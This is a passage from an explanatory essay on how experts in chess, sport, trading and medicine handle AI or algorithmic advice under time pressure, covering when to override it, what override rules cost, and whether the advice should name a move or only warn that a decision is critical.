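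Haduong and Smith later added a second experiment, retitled the paper *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, and no longer found a consistent benefit. Workers with money at stake spent 40% longer on their first answer and 10% longer considering the advice, with little effect on accuracy. Those with a 30-second limit rushed, often finishing with time to spare, and handled both good and bad advice less well. One said, "I ended up relying on the AI's decision and just went with it."

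These workers gave a first answer before they saw the advice, and some still deferred too much. When people do little better than chance at a task, their first answer is often a guess, so it does little to prevent too much deference.

Another paper, *Raising the Stakes* (Johnson, 2025), found that higher stakes could lead people to make more mistakes when an AI was wrong. Fifty-two people diagnosed an invented bone disease in virtual creatures, with help from an AI that was right on 28 of 40 images. The high-stakes group had more money to lose and read that the disease was life-threatening. They took longer than the low-stakes group but made more of these mistakes. Longer thought was associated with better resistance to harmful advice only in the low-stakes group.

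On the other hand, *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found that having money at stake made people request AI advice less often, override it more often and answer more accurately. Stakes therefore have no single effect on deference, and may lead one person to examine the advice and another to follow it to avoid blame.

More preparation helps an expert who lacks time, but it won't reassure one who fears being blamed. Trainers should vary the time limit and the stakes separately before combining them, so they can tell which one caused a mistake.

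### How chess players spend their time

Online chess sites and electronic clocks record how long players take over each move, and engines can score the moves. These data show how much worse people play when they rush and have no adviser.

*Decisions and Performance Under Bounded Rationality* covers more than 100,000 moves from professional tournaments between 2014 and 2017. Players made worse moves when they had less time left, but their quick moves were better on average than their slower ones. *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (2016) also found that blunders were more common on moves that took longer.

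This doesn't mean that players should think less. They play obvious moves quickly and spend longer on difficult ones, and experienced players may recognise a good move at once. A coach's slow decisions may look worse than his quick ones for the same reasons.

The 2016 study also found that the danger of a position mattered more than the time available. Weak players with 5 to 8 seconds left blundered less often when 40% of the possible moves were blunders than much stronger players with 42 to 58 seconds left did when 80% were. Time still matters in a given position, since the imitation program in *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess* blundered much less when it had plenty of time. But an expert who expects to be short of time may gain more by avoiding complicated situations than by saving a few seconds.

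In principle, a player should keep thinking about a move until another second would be worth more later in the game. Howard (2024), in *A Check for Rational Inattention*, tested this with millions of online moves. Strong players came close to this balance, while weaker players spent too long on the current move. Players moved further from the balance when they had less time, but a simple intervention brought them closer to it.

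Players also spend time on choices that hardly matter. *Not all Chess960 positions are equally complex* (2025) found that good players in fast online games thought longest when the best move was only about a tenth of a pawn better than the alternative. They couldn't see the engine's evaluation, so they didn't know how small the difference was. An adviser could help by sending an attention signal, which indicates only that a decision is critical.

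Time pressure can also change which moves a player prefers. Carow and Witzig studied six Chess World Cups from 2013 to 2023, in which players who tied a match played further games with less time. Under time pressure, professionals chose safer moves, meaning moves whose results depended less on the opponent's reply. The effect was especially strong in games they had to win to stay in the tournament, when caution would seem least useful.

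Complexity has a similar effect. *Complexity and Choice* (Salant and Spenkuch, 2022) uses hundreds of millions of moves to show that experienced players choose the best move less often when it is complex. More time reduces this problem. A hurried expert might therefore reject good advice because it is bold or hard to understand, although neither study included an adviser. A coach can look for this pattern by comparing the decisions he makes after a timeout with those he makes without one.

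### What to settle before the clock starts

An expert can agree on some responses in advance. *From 911 to Hospital* (Hou, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) cites a simulation by LeBlanc and colleagues in which paramedics treated a heart patient under stress. The paramedics still carried out well-rehearsed checklist steps, but their communication, recall of the case and overall performance got worse.

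A football team could agree before a game to go for it on fourth and one past midfield unless the regular quarterback is out. The exception matters as much as the rule, because a hurried coach may not think of it. The team should rehearse both and review them after each game in case opponents have adapted.

Some decisions will not fit any rule, so the expert also needs to reserve time for them. A coach can keep one timeout for a decision on which he strongly disagrees with the model. But a timeout he never uses might have prevented an earlier mistake, so the reserve should shrink as the contest nears its end and fewer surprises remain.

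### A ten-minute budget

Suppose a trader has ten minutes until the market closes and 20 recommendations from a model. Four are for large orders and 16 for small ones. A good large order earns $1,500, while a faulty one loses $20,000. A faulty small order loses $1,000. About 5% of recommendations are faulty, and a full check takes 100 seconds, catches half of the faulty ones and never rejects a good one. (All these figures are invented.)

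Checking a large order is worth 5% × ½ × $20,000, or $500. Checking a small one is worth $25. If the trader divided the ten minutes evenly, each recommendation would get 30 seconds, which is too short for a full check. A better plan is to let the small orders go through automatically, within a size limit agreed that morning, and spend the time on the large ones.

| Time | What the trader does |
|---|---|
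| 0:00–1:00 | Writes down a first answer for each large order, 15 seconds each |
| 1:00–7:40 | Sees the recommendations and checks the four large orders, 100 seconds each |
| 7:40–9:40 | Investigates any problem that the checks have revealed |
| 9:40–10:00 | Sends the approved orders |

The four checks save $2,000 on average. The trader could use the two-minute reserve to check a small order, but that would be worth only $25. If a check reveals a problem he can't resolve by 9:40, he cancels the order. He should set that rule in advance, because at 9:39 he will be tempted to give himself another minute.

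Now suppose a computer fault leaves him with no time to check one of the large orders. On average, sending it unchecked earns 95% × $1,500 − 5% × $20,000, or $425, so following the advice is still better than doing nothing. If 10% of recommendations were faulty, the same order would lose $650 on average, so he should not send it. He breaks even at a fault rate of about 7%.

The trader can't work this out at the last minute, and he may not have enough records to work it out beforehand, because reliably telling a 5% fault rate from a 7% one takes more than a thousand past cases. If he has too few, he can agree in advance to reduce the size of any order he can't check.

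### Decisions too fast to check

A trader who approves 40 orders a minute has 1.5 seconds for each. If a proper check takes 100 seconds, his approval delays the orders without improving them. The firm can add staff, check a random sample, accept fewer recommendations, or let the machine act alone within strict limits.

A firm can calculate how many recommendations its staff have time to check. Ten people who each need 100 seconds per check can review 360 an hour. If the machine produces 2,000 an hour, the firm should decide which 360 to check and what happens to the rest. Otherwise staff will leave decisions to the machine without anyone having chosen that policy, much as the programmers studied by Padmakumar and colleagues gave more of their work to AI under the shorter deadline.

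In war, such choices can have far graver consequences. In the US-Israeli war on Iran that began on 28 February 2026, Maven, an AI-enabled system made by Palantir, helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. That averages one every 86 seconds, but staff can work in parallel and prepare targets in advance, so the average does not show how long anyone spent checking each target. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) says press reports citing US officials blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, Outlook India reported in September 2026. Maven reportedly ran Claude, a model made by Anthropic. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if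 any, Claude had in the strike, The Next Web reported in June. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November, and the press reports do not establish whether a shortage of time contributed.

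## When to let the expert overrule the machine

Checking a recommendation is a waste of time if the expert isn't allowed to act on what he finds. But an expert who is free to reject any recommendation will also reject good ones, so a club or trading firm has to decide in advance when he can overrule the machine. Overruling it improves decisions only if the expert has relevant information the machine lacks and follows its advice when he has nothing to add.

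Suppose a trading desk's signals normally earn $300 each. Now and then the trader knows a fact that the model lacks, such as a merger announced after the model's data closed, and following the signal would lose $2,000. (These figures are invented.) Cancelling one of those bad trades saves $2,000, while cancelling any other trade gives up $300. If *r* is the share of his cancellations that rest on such a fact, they pay when

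*r* × $2,000 > (1 − *r*) × $300,

which means that *r* must be above 13%. The trader can cancel six good trades for every bad one and still help the firm. If the facts he knows save only $300 each, he has to be right more than half the time.

### Why people see too many broken legs

The classic example of a justified override comes from the psychologist Paul Meehl, whose 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* compared clinicians' forecasts with those of formulas. Suppose an equation gives a 90% chance that a professor will go to the cinema tonight. If his doctor then mentions that he has just broken his leg, any sensible person would override the equation.

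The broken leg is a good reason to overrule the equation because the fact is certain, practically settles the question, and is too rare for the equation to include. Few of the reasons experts give for an override are as good. A coach who feels that his team has momentum can't be sure of it and doesn't know how many points it is worth. He may also be reacting to a lead already included in the model.

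Dawes, Faust and Meehl (1989), in *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment*, concluded that clinicians who were free to depart from a formula found too many exceptions, so they made more wrong corrections than right ones. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) reviews later experiments and similarly concludes that people typically misjudged when and how to depart from an algorithm. Judges across the United States regularly departed from algorithmic advice, usually for the worse. Neither clinicians nor judges face an opponent and a running clock, but those pressures seem unlikely to make anyone better at spotting exceptions.

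Part of the explanation is arithmetic. Suppose that one signal in 100 has a real broken leg, and that the trader notices every one but also wrongly sees one in 10% of the other signals. He will cancel about ten good trades for each bad one. Even with this accuracy, only 9% of his overrides rest on a real broken leg, which is below the 13% the desk needs.

Experts can also easily find false broken legs, or exceptions that don't justify overruling the model, because every case has something unusual about it. A trader who dislikes a signal can point to a new chief executive, an approaching holiday or an odd-looking chart. Whether he looks for such exceptions may depend on how sure he feels, but he can feel certain that a share will fall without having any information that the model lacks.

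Experts learn only slowly from experience which of their overrides were mistakes. When a football coach is advised to go for it on fourth down but kicks instead, nobody sees what the attempt would have achieved, and he is likely to remember the overrides that worked.

### A baseball team managed from a tablet

On 6 September 2025, the Oakland Ballers, a club in baseball's independent Pioneer League, let software manage a home game against the Great Falls Voyagers. The software chose the line-up and substitutes and decided when to change pitchers, and the manager, Aaron Miles, followed its instructions from a tablet.

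Miles overrode the software once, to replace the starting catcher, who was ill. Ynetnews' *From moneyball to machineball* reported that the catcher had woken up with a headache and that the program didn't have that information. This is an almost literal example of a "broken leg", a decisive fact that the expert knows and the model lacks. Before the game, This Is Tucson had reported that Miles might have to step in if a player was injured or needed rest. When he tried AI earlier in the season, he also found that one roster was from the previous year. He could correct both problems without being a better strategist than the software.

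The game provides much less evidence about strategy, because the developers had built the system to imitate Miles. Ministry of Sport's *Oakland Ballers to Make History with AI-Managed Baseball Game* reports that he had suggested beforehand that it might mirror his approach. Afterwards he told reporters, "I would have made those same moves." A manager's agreement with an imitation of himself is no evidence that either is right. Such an adviser can keep a manager consistent on a bad day, but it will tend to repeat his habitual mistakes.

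The outcome can't show whether the pitching change was a good one either. The official record, the Pioneer League's *September 6, 2025 Great Falls Voyagers at Oakland Ballers* (2025), shows that Connor Sullivan replaced James Colyer with two out in the eighth inning and Oakland leading 1–0. Sullivan got the third out, but in the ninth, with Oakland ahead 2–0, he gave up a home run that tied the game. Fans booed the change. Oakland then won the short home-run contest that the league uses to break ties.

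### Traders who knew nothing the algorithm didn't

The most direct experiment on overriding a trading algorithm comes from the University of Pisa. In *Trade-offs in the design of financial algorithms* (Gaudeul and Giannetti, 2023), 409 people, mostly students, traded three invented shares on their phones or computers. Prices changed every eight hours for three weeks. Participants traded alone for one week and with an algorithm for another, in an order that varied between groups, and then chose how to trade in the third. They earned the value of their portfolio at the end of one of the weeks, picked at random.

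Each share was in either a good state, with a 70% chance of rising at each step, or a bad one, with a 30% chance. It stayed in the same state 80% of the time. A share that had just risen was therefore more likely to rise again, and the best strategy was usually to keep risers and sell fallers. Many investors instead sell winners too early and hold on to losers, perhaps because selling at a loss means admitting a mistake. This tendency is called the *disposition effect*.

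Some participants got an active algorithm that followed the best strategy. Others got a passive one that blocked all trading, which at least prevented bad trades. Both algorithms were in charge only every second round. About half of each group could override the algorithm's decisions. Gaudeul and Giannetti scored each person's trading from −1, for always doing the opposite of the best strategy, to +1, for always following it.

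| Condition | Average trading score in the first week | Share who chose the algorithm for the third week |
|---|---|---|
| No algorithm | 0.02 | Not applicable |
| Passive, no overrides | 0.13 | 27.4% |
| Passive, with overrides | 0.17 | 37.0% |
| Active, no overrides | 0.55 | 39.6% |
| Active, with overrides | 0.32 | 43.4% |

Letting participants override the active algorithm reduced the improvement it brought by about 44%. They overrode 21.9% of its decisions, but only 12.0% of the passive algorithm's. An ideal trader would have overridden the passive algorithm more often than the active one, because the passive algorithm was missing good trades and the active one was already trading as well as possible.

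Every override of the active algorithm's strategy was a mistake by design, because participants saw only the prices, which the algorithm had already used. The experiment therefore measures how much overrides hurt performance when people have no information the algorithm lacks. A trader at a bank might have such information, for example from speaking to a client that morning or noticing a faulty data feed.

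Against this cost, Gaudeul and Giannetti set the benefit of wider adoption, since an algorithm that nobody uses helps nobody. They conclude that the right to override increases adoption while still improving trading. For the active algorithm, their own figures give a less favourable answer. The version without overrides raised the trading score by 0.54 and 39.6% of people chose it, a gain of about 0.21 for each person offered it. The version with overrides raised the score by 0.30 and 43.4% chose it, a gain of about 0.13. About 70% would have had to choose the second version for it to do as much good as the first. (This assumes that people who chose the algorithm would gain as much from it as the average participant had in the first week.)

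The effect on adoption is also uncertain. Across both algorithms, 40% chose a version that they could override and 33% chose one that they couldn't. By a simple test, this difference could be due to chance. In the paper's regressions, however, people who had used the algorithm in the week just before choosing showed a clear preference for overrides.

An employer can require its traders to use an algorithm, so voluntary adoption matters less to a trading firm than to a company selling software to the public. It still matters somewhat, because traders who resent the algorithm may find ways around it. Allowing small adjustments, like those Dietvorst and colleagues allowed, may win traders over and cost the firm less than a full right to override.

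Participants were unlikely to learn from their results that they should leave the active algorithm alone. The best strategy was right only 54.8% of the time, compared with 50% for doing nothing and 45.2% for the opposite strategy. In a week with 63 decisions, luck alone typically moves a success rate by about six points either way. People still based their choice largely on results. Of the quarter who had been least successful on their own, 46% chose the algorithm, compared with 31% of the most successful quarter. Of those who turned it down, 40% said their main reason was that they liked to keep control, while 25% said it was that they thought the algorithm made their results worse.

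### Buyers who did know something

In a field experiment, Saravanan Kesavan and Tarun Kushwaha tested overrides by people who had information of their own. George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* describes the study, which took place at a company that sells replacement car parts across the United States. An algorithm used car registrations, weather and sales histories to flag slow-selling products for removal from each store. The buyers, who decide what the stores stock, rejected more than half of its recommendations.

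Kesavan and Kushwaha had the company honour the buyers' overrides in some stores and ignore them in a random selection of others. Over 12 months and more than 30,000 products, the stores that honoured the overrides were 5.77% less profitable. But overrides raised profit by more than 23% on products new to the market. The algorithm did better than the buyers on established and declining products, which made up most of the range.

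The likely reason is that a new part has no sales history for the algorithm to use, while the buyers can get early news from suppliers. Car dealers handle most repairs under warranty and order the parts from the manufacturers, so the manufacturers learn which parts are starting to fail before an outside retailer does. In interviews, the buyers confirmed that they often talked with suppliers about this.

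These buyers had real knowledge, but they also overrode the algorithm on old products, where a friend at the manufacturer could add little to years of sales figures. A rule that allowed overrides only for new products would probably have kept most of the gain and avoided the loss. The company could easily write such a rule, because everyone knows whether a product is new before anyone disagrees about it. A trading firm could make a similar exception for newly listed shares, which have hardly any price history.

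The percentages won't apply to a trading desk, because stocking decisions have no opponent and take months to play out. But a trading firm can use the same method to measure what its traders' overrides are worth, by honouring a random half of them and following the machine's signal in the rest. It would need to exclude cases where ignoring the trader could be dangerous, such as an obviously faulty price.

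### Studies that compare people with machines

Several well-known trading studies that are often cited for or against human judgment only compare people with algorithms. None of them includes a case of a trader rejecting a recommendation.

*Human vs. Machine* (Liaudinskas, 2019) compares the most active professional day-traders with the most active algorithms, using every trade on the Copenhagen stock exchange in 2016 and 2017. The comparison was possible because the exchange registers whether a person or a program runs each account. The people showed a substantial disposition effect and the algorithms almost none. If trading had stopped at a random moment, the average person's positions from that day would have lost €435 over the next eight trading hours, while the average algorithm's would have gained €259.

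Some of his other results suggest that emotion played a part. When people sold at a loss, they more often used orders that trade immediately at whatever price is available, as if to get it over with. Their disposition effect, unlike the algorithms', also varied with the weather.

These traders didn't receive advice from the algorithms, so the study can't show what would have happened if they had. But it suggests that if a trader's overrides consist mostly of selling shares that are in profit when the signal says to hold, he may be acting on the disposition effect rather than on anything he knows. To check, the firm can compare how often he overrides signals on winning and losing positions.

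Evidence from the New York Stock Exchange suggests that human traders can improve on electronic trading alone. In 2020 the exchange closed its trading floor because of the pandemic and continued electronically. Brogaard, Ringgenberg and Roesch compared its shares with those on the fully electronic Nasdaq exchange, before and after the closure. University at Buffalo's *Not so fast, robots* (2023) reports that pricing errors on the New York exchange rose by 2–6%. Roesch says floor traders help because they pass on information in a way that electronic trading can't, and because clients can give them some latitude in how to carry out an order.

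That supports the idea that people can hold useful information a machine lacks. But the study measured how well the whole market worked when one group of people left it, so it can't show how well those people could tell when a recommendation was wrong.

Comparisons of investment funds have a similar limit. *Man vs. Machine* (Harvey, Rattray and colleagues, 2017) found that hedge funds run by rules and those run by managers' judgment performed about equally well after adjusting for risk. According to CXO Advisory, the researchers counted a fund as rule-based if its description contained a term such as "algorithm" or "model". A fund whose managers overrode half of its signals could easily have been counted as rule-based.

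The pandemic was a broken-leg case for trading models, since none of them had data on anything like it. CAIA, an association for investment professionals, reports that rule-based funds did especially poorly in the crisis, perhaps for that reason. It also points out that there is little evidence people do well in a crash. To override a model well, a trader needs to know that the model is wrong and have a better idea of what to do.

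### What trading firms have published

There is little evidence on overrides from inside trading firms. The firms record the exact time of every signal and order and the price that followed, but they have little reason to show competitors where their models fail or how often their traders ignore them.

When they do publish, they tend to describe policy. *The Impact of Fully Committing to Behavioural Recommendations* (Whicheloe, 2023), written for the investment firm Man GLG, discusses using data to stop fund managers from selling winners and keeping losers. Whicheloe writes on HedgeNordic that the framework is there "to aid the discretionary manager, not to overrule them." He also warns that the analysts who make the recommendations have their own biases, such as looking for evidence that supports what they already believe. At such a firm, the manager's own choice stands unless the manager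 accepts the machine's advice, so a busy manager who does nothing has in effect rejected it.

Joel Greenblatt's investment firm, which picked American shares by a formula, let clients choose between accounts that followed the formula automatically and accounts in which they picked from its list and decided when to trade. *Adding Your Two Cents May Cost a Lot Over the Long Term* (Greenblatt, 2012) reports that over two years the automatic accounts gained 84.1% and the self-managed ones 59.4%, while the S&P 500 gained 62.7%. The clients' decisions seem to have erased the formula's whole advantage over the index. But these were private investors, not professional traders, and those who wanted to manage their own accounts may have differed from the rest in other ways.

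There is little research so far on when to override language models in trading. *TrustTrade* (2026) gave people information in stages, starting with price movements and ending with news, and compared their choices at each stage with those of nine traders based on language models. The people's early choices usually matched their final ones, while the models changed course more often. That might make the models harder to supervise, because a trader could approve one recommendation and find a different one minutes later. But consistency can also be a sign of stubbornness. The people in the experiment also worked alone, so it didn't test whether they could catch a model's mistakes.

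### Human-and-engine teams in chess

For years the most quoted argument for keeping a person in charge of a machine came from chess. In 2005 the website Playchess held a *freestyle* tournament, in which players could use any help they liked. Two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won it using three computers, finishing ahead of grandmasters who also had engines. In *The Chess Master and the Computer* (2010), Garry Kasparov attributed their win to their skill at getting the programs to analyze the right positions deeply. He concluded that when both players have machines, a weak player with a better method can beat a strong player.

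The two amateurs knew no more chess than their rivals, but they passed the test for a useful override, mostly because of what they knew about the engines. Engines at that time often recommended different moves and had well-known weaknesses, so a person who understood the programs could decide which one to trust and which line to examine further.

The advantage of human-and-engine teams over engines alone seems to have lasted about a decade. *The Three Breakthroughs That Have Finally Unleashed AI on the World* (Kelly, 2014) reported that in a freestyle chess event that year, the teams won 53 games and engines alone won 42. The totals are weak evidence, because they don't show how many of each took part or how powerful their computers were.

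Engines have improved greatly since then, and large freestyle events have become rare, so there is little public evidence on how people perform with current ones. The nearest substitute is correspondence chess, where players may use engines. Almost every game in recent world championship finals has been a draw. A player whose judgment added much to the engine's analysis should win more often, so the draws suggest that human judgment adds little. They can't show that it adds nothing, because all the competitors are strong human-and-engine teams and chess may be a draw when neither side makes a serious mistake.

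A chess player can still be right to overrule the engine in a few cases. Engines can misevaluate a *fortress*, a position in which the weaker side has built a defence that can't be broken. The engine may show a large advantage for move after move while a strong player sees that the stronger side can't make progress. A player also knows things about himself and his opponent that a standard engine doesn't take into account. When preparing for a game that he must play unaided, he can reasonably reject the engine's first choice because he wouldn't know how to continue. That reason doesn't apply if he can consult the engine throughout the game, and overruling it then because he prefers another move will almost always make his position worse.

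### The average result of combining people and AI

Chess is an extreme case of a wider pattern. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments in many fields. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. The shortfall was fairly small, at 0.23 standard deviations (confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39).

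Combining people with AI tended to improve on both when the people were better than the AI to begin with, but tended to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. Combining them reduced performance on tasks that required a decision, such as telling fake reviews from genuine ones, and gave better results on tasks that involved creating something, such as writing.

Someone who is worse than the machine at a task will often, but not always, be worse at noticing when the machine has failed at it. In the alien-medicine puzzles by Swaroop and colleagues, people without a timer did better with the AI's advice than either people or the AI did alone. They could check the AI's reasons, so they could catch its mistakes without being better at the task overall.

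The experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled date from 2020 to mid-2023, before the strongest language models were released. In a later trial, doctors who could use a language model scored well below the model alone. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave 50 doctors written cases to diagnose. The median score was 76% for doctors who could use OpenAI's GPT-4 and 74% for those who couldn't. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it.

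The doctors had only the written cases, so they couldn't examine a patient and find something that wasn't in the model's input. Experiments often give both sides the same information to make the comparison fair, but this removes the best reason for an override. An employer should therefore not use an average from such studies to abolish overrides for a coach who can see that his quarterback is limping. The studies do suggest that a coach who has only the model's information should seldom overrule a model that performs better than he does.

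### Override rules and what they cost

An employer can leave experts free to override, limit how often they do it, require a reason, or allow overrides only for listed causes. The table compares these rules for the trading desk described earlier, assuming it gets 1,000 signals a quarter, 20 of which are bad trades that the trader could recognise. As before, cancelling a bad trade saves $2,000 and cancelling a good one gives up $300. The table also relies on assumptions about how traders would respond to each rule, which no study has measured, so the rules could rank differently at another desk.

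| Rule | Bad trades cancelled, out of 20 | Good trades cancelled | Gain or loss from overrides | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free | 18 | 150 | −$9,000 | Good advice rejected |
| At most 20 a quarter | 10 | 10 | +$17,000 | Bad trades that go through to save overrides for later |
| With a stated reason | 16 | 60 | +$14,000 | Time, and practice at writing excuses |
| Only for listed causes | 12 | 5 | +$22,500 | Bad trades that nobody foresaw |

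Letting experts override the machine freely is the simplest rule and takes no time to administer. It suits experts whose records show that enough of their overrides rest on real knowledge, and decisions in which a mistaken override does little harm. It is riskier in other cases. In Pisa, participants who could override a good algorithm lost almost half of its benefit.

A limit on overrides makes the expert choose among his objections. Financial Analyst Guide, a study aid for an investment exam, gives the example of a manager who may override a model up to three times a quarter and must record why. Tennis long had a similar rule that allowed each player a fixed number of wrong challenges to line calls per set. But situations the model doesn't account for don't arise at a steady rate. A market crisis may produce 20 in a morning, while in a quiet quarter the manager may use up his remaining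 overrides just because he has them.

Gaudeul and Giannetti suggest putting a price on overrides instead. In the invented example, the firm could charge the trader's bonus account $300 for each cancelled trade, which is the cost of cancelling a good one. It would also have to credit him with a share of the losses he prevents. Otherwise he would pay for every override while the firm kept all the benefit, and he would let bad trades through.

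A requirement to give a reason works best if the expert has to name a fact and explain why the machine doesn't have it. An expert could write "Merger announced at 3:10, data closed at 3:00", for example, but not "I don't like the chart". A coach with 40 seconds to decide can't write a sentence, but he can say "quarterback" or "wind" and have an assistant note it down. Experts soon learn which words go unchallenged, so someone must read the reasons afterwards and check whether, for example, the coach is using "wind" as an excuse on calm days.

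Listing the permitted causes for an override gets that work done before the contest. The list could include an injury or illness missing from the model's data, a wrong or outdated input, a recent rule change, and a case with almost no history. Miles's replacement of his catcher and a correction to the outdated roster would both have qualified. In retail, the list might contain only new products. The expert can then check his objection against the list in seconds, even under pressure.

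No list of causes for overruling the machine would have included a pandemic in 2019. A firm can guard against such gaps by letting the trader cancel or shrink any order, but enlarge or reverse one only for a listed cause. This limits the damage from an unforeseen event, though the firm will miss some good trades. The rule is separate from any legal duty the firm has to be able to stop its algorithms. A football coach has no equivalent safe option, because kicking can also lose the game. He needs a named person, agreed before the match, who can declare that the model doesn't apply that day.

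Whichever rule a firm adopts, it should record the overrides that the rule prevented as well as those it allowed. In trading this is fairly easy, because the price after a cancelled order is visible, although a large order would have moved it. Judging a trader's record still takes time. If 18 of 168 overrides rest on a real fact, as under the free rule in the table, the share is 11%, but the true rate could plausibly be between 7% and 16%. The desk needed 13%, so a full quarter of trading would be too short to tell whether this trader's overrides were worth having.

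## How to choose the form in which advice is given

How a machine presents its advice affects whether an expert notices that the advice is bad. Suppose a chess player in training reaches a position where one move wins and most others don't. A program could show him the winning move, or warn him that the position is critical and leave him to find the move. It could also list three good moves for him to choose from, or recommend a slightly weaker move that leads to a position he knows how to play.

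The same engine could produce all four forms of advice, but they leave the player with different amounts of work and different mistakes to make. A football analyst has a similar choice. He can tell the coach to go for it, warn him that the decision matters a lot, or just rule out a punt.

### Showing the move or giving a warning

An *action signal* recommends a particular decision, while an *attention signal* only warns that a decision is critical. In INSEAD Knowledge's *Should AI Nudge You or Tell You What to Do?*, Poulidis, Ge and colleagues describe an experiment comparing the two with about 300 chess players from 55 countries, 36 of whom held master titles. The participants played full games. In some, a program showed them the best move at certain critical moments, in others it flagged such moments without showing a move, and in the rest they had no help.

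Both kinds of signal were better than no help. Action signals improved the flagged moves most, but once players were on their own again, they made more mistakes, took longer to decide and struggled to get back into a rhythm. One participant said, "I got lazy and just trusted the (action) signals without calculating." Attention signals made players slow down and think, which improved the flagged moves by less but also improved the moves that followed.

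For expert players, attention signals provided over 70% of the benefit of action signals. Weaker players benefited less from attention signals. A strong player can often find a winning move once they know one exists, while a beginner may look for five minutes and still miss it.

Poulidis and colleagues call the later decline the "uncharted waters" effect and attribute it to the player's reduced effort and interrupted train of thought. It may also occur because an engine's move can lead to a position that the player would never have reached alone and doesn't understand. After a warning, he chooses his own move and probably has a plan for the next one.

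Players may play worse after taking an engine's advice because they have stopped calculating or because the advice has led them into an unfamiliar position. A trainer could separate these causes by having some players work out and write down their own move before they see the engine's. If they still play worse afterwards, the unfamiliar position is the more likely cause, and showing them how the game might continue could help. If they no longer play worse, the cause was that they had stopped calculating.

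The article doesn't report how large the decline was, or whether the 70% refers to the flagged moves or to whole games. Both matter, because the better signal depends on how many unaided moves follow it. In an invented example, an action signal saves 80 centipawns on the flagged move but leads to a loss of 5 on each unaided move after it, while a warning saves 45 on the flagged move and 2 on each unaided move. If eight unaided moves follow, the action signal saves 40 centipawns in total and the warning saves 61. If only two follow before the next signal, the action signal saves 70 and the warning saves 49. An analyst who scored only the flagged moves would prefer the action signal in both cases.

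A warning is useful only if the expert has time to act on it. A coach who is told that his options differ by six points of win probability has a good reason to call a timeout. If he has no timeouts left and ten seconds on the clock, he needs the recommendation itself, provided it is reliable. In training, there is more time and the aim is to improve the player, which favours warnings. *AI-Enabled Chess Training* describes a 12-week trial in which students who got only warnings before their moves improved by 64%, while those who could also ask to see the best move improved by 30%.

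A program that gives warnings can also do harm when it misses a critical position. A player who is used to warnings may take the lack of one to mean that nothing important is happening, and play quickly. If the program flags eight of every ten critical positions, he may handle the other two worse than he would have without the program. A trainer can check for this by comparing how players do on critical positions that the program missed with how they do on similar positions in games without warnings.

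### Why the engine's best move can be bad advice

Because Stockfish's choice assumes perfect play afterwards, it suits a player who can consult it on every move, but not one who gets a single suggestion and then has to continue alone. *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions*, by Saumik Narayanan and three colleagues, proposes recommending the move that gives this particular player the best prospects. The value of suggesting a move is

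gain = Q_H(*s*, *a*) − V_H(*s*).

Here *s* is the position, *a* is the suggested move, and H is the human player. V_H(*s*) is the player's expected score from the position if they play as they normally would, counting a win as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0. Q_H(*s*, *a*) is their expected score if they play the suggested move and then continue as normal.

In a hypothetical position, White can sacrifice a rook and force checkmate, but only by finding nine more exact moves. He has a 90% chance of finding each one, and he loses if he misses any. His chance of finding all nine is 0.9⁹, or about 39%. He could instead exchange queens, which leads to a simple endgame with an extra pawn, or make a quiet move that keeps the game level.

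| Move | Score the engine expects | Chance that White plays it unaided | Score White can expect, Q_H | Gain from suggesting it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rook sacrifice | 1.00 | 10% | 0.39 | −0.16 |
| Queen exchange | 0.80 | 30% | 0.70 | +0.15 |
| Quiet move | 0.50 | 60% | 0.50 | −0.05 |

Without advice, White can expect 0.1 × 0.39 + 0.3 × 0.70 + 0.6 × 0.50, which is about 0.55. The engine's first choice would lower this to 0.39, while the queen exchange would raise it to 0.70. But if White could also ask the engine about each of the next nine moves, he should sacrifice the rook.

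The formula also shows when to give advice. An adviser limited to one suggestion per game should give it where the gain is largest. During the game nobody knows whether a better opportunity will come later, so the adviser must compare the gain available now with the value of saving its suggestion. It could use the same calculation to decide when to send a warning. For example, a position in which one move wins isn't worth flagging to a player who would find the move anyway.

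### What happened when people played on

To estimate Q_H and V_H, Narayanan and colleagues trained a program on 256 million positions from games on the chess site Lichess. Given a position and a player's rating, it predicts what such a player would do and how the game would probably end. They then took 100,000 random positions at each of five ratings, from 800 (a beginner) to 2,400 (master strength). From each position they simulated 64 continuations after the move the human had played, after Stockfish's choice, and after the move fitted to the player.

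The fitted move did best at every rating. Its advantage over Stockfish's move was more than two percentage points for players rated 800 but only about 0.3 points for those rated 2,400, who are better at following up a strong move. However, the same program chose the fitted moves and played out the games, so the simulation would tend to favour those moves even if the program predicted human play poorly.

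The researchers also simulated whole games in which the adviser could step in repeatedly. The fitted moves did better than Stockfish's as long as the adviser chose no more than half of the moves for players rated 800, or about 5% for players rated 2,400. Above those limits Stockfish's moves did better, because the fitted moves are chosen on the assumption that the player will continue alone, which is wrong when the adviser steps in often.

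They then tested the idea in 600 games played by 20 people from local chess clubs. Each person played on from 30 positions against an imitation of a human opponent, with three minutes per game plus two seconds per move. In a third of the games, the starting position already included the fitted move. In another third it included Stockfish's move, and in the rest the player chose the move without help.

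Players rated below 2,000 did significantly better after the fitted move than after Stockfish's move or without help. In the lowest-rated group, the difference was more than 35 percentage points. For players rated between 2,000 and 2,400, the fitted move had no advantage over Stockfish's.

These differences are much larger than anyone should expect in ordinary games, because the researchers used only positions where their program predicted that the fitted move would be at least 20 points better than both Stockfish's move and the player's usual one. With random positions, they might have needed tens of thousands of games to detect any difference. The study is good evidence that a strong move can be too hard for an ordinary player to follow up, but it doesn't show how often this happens.

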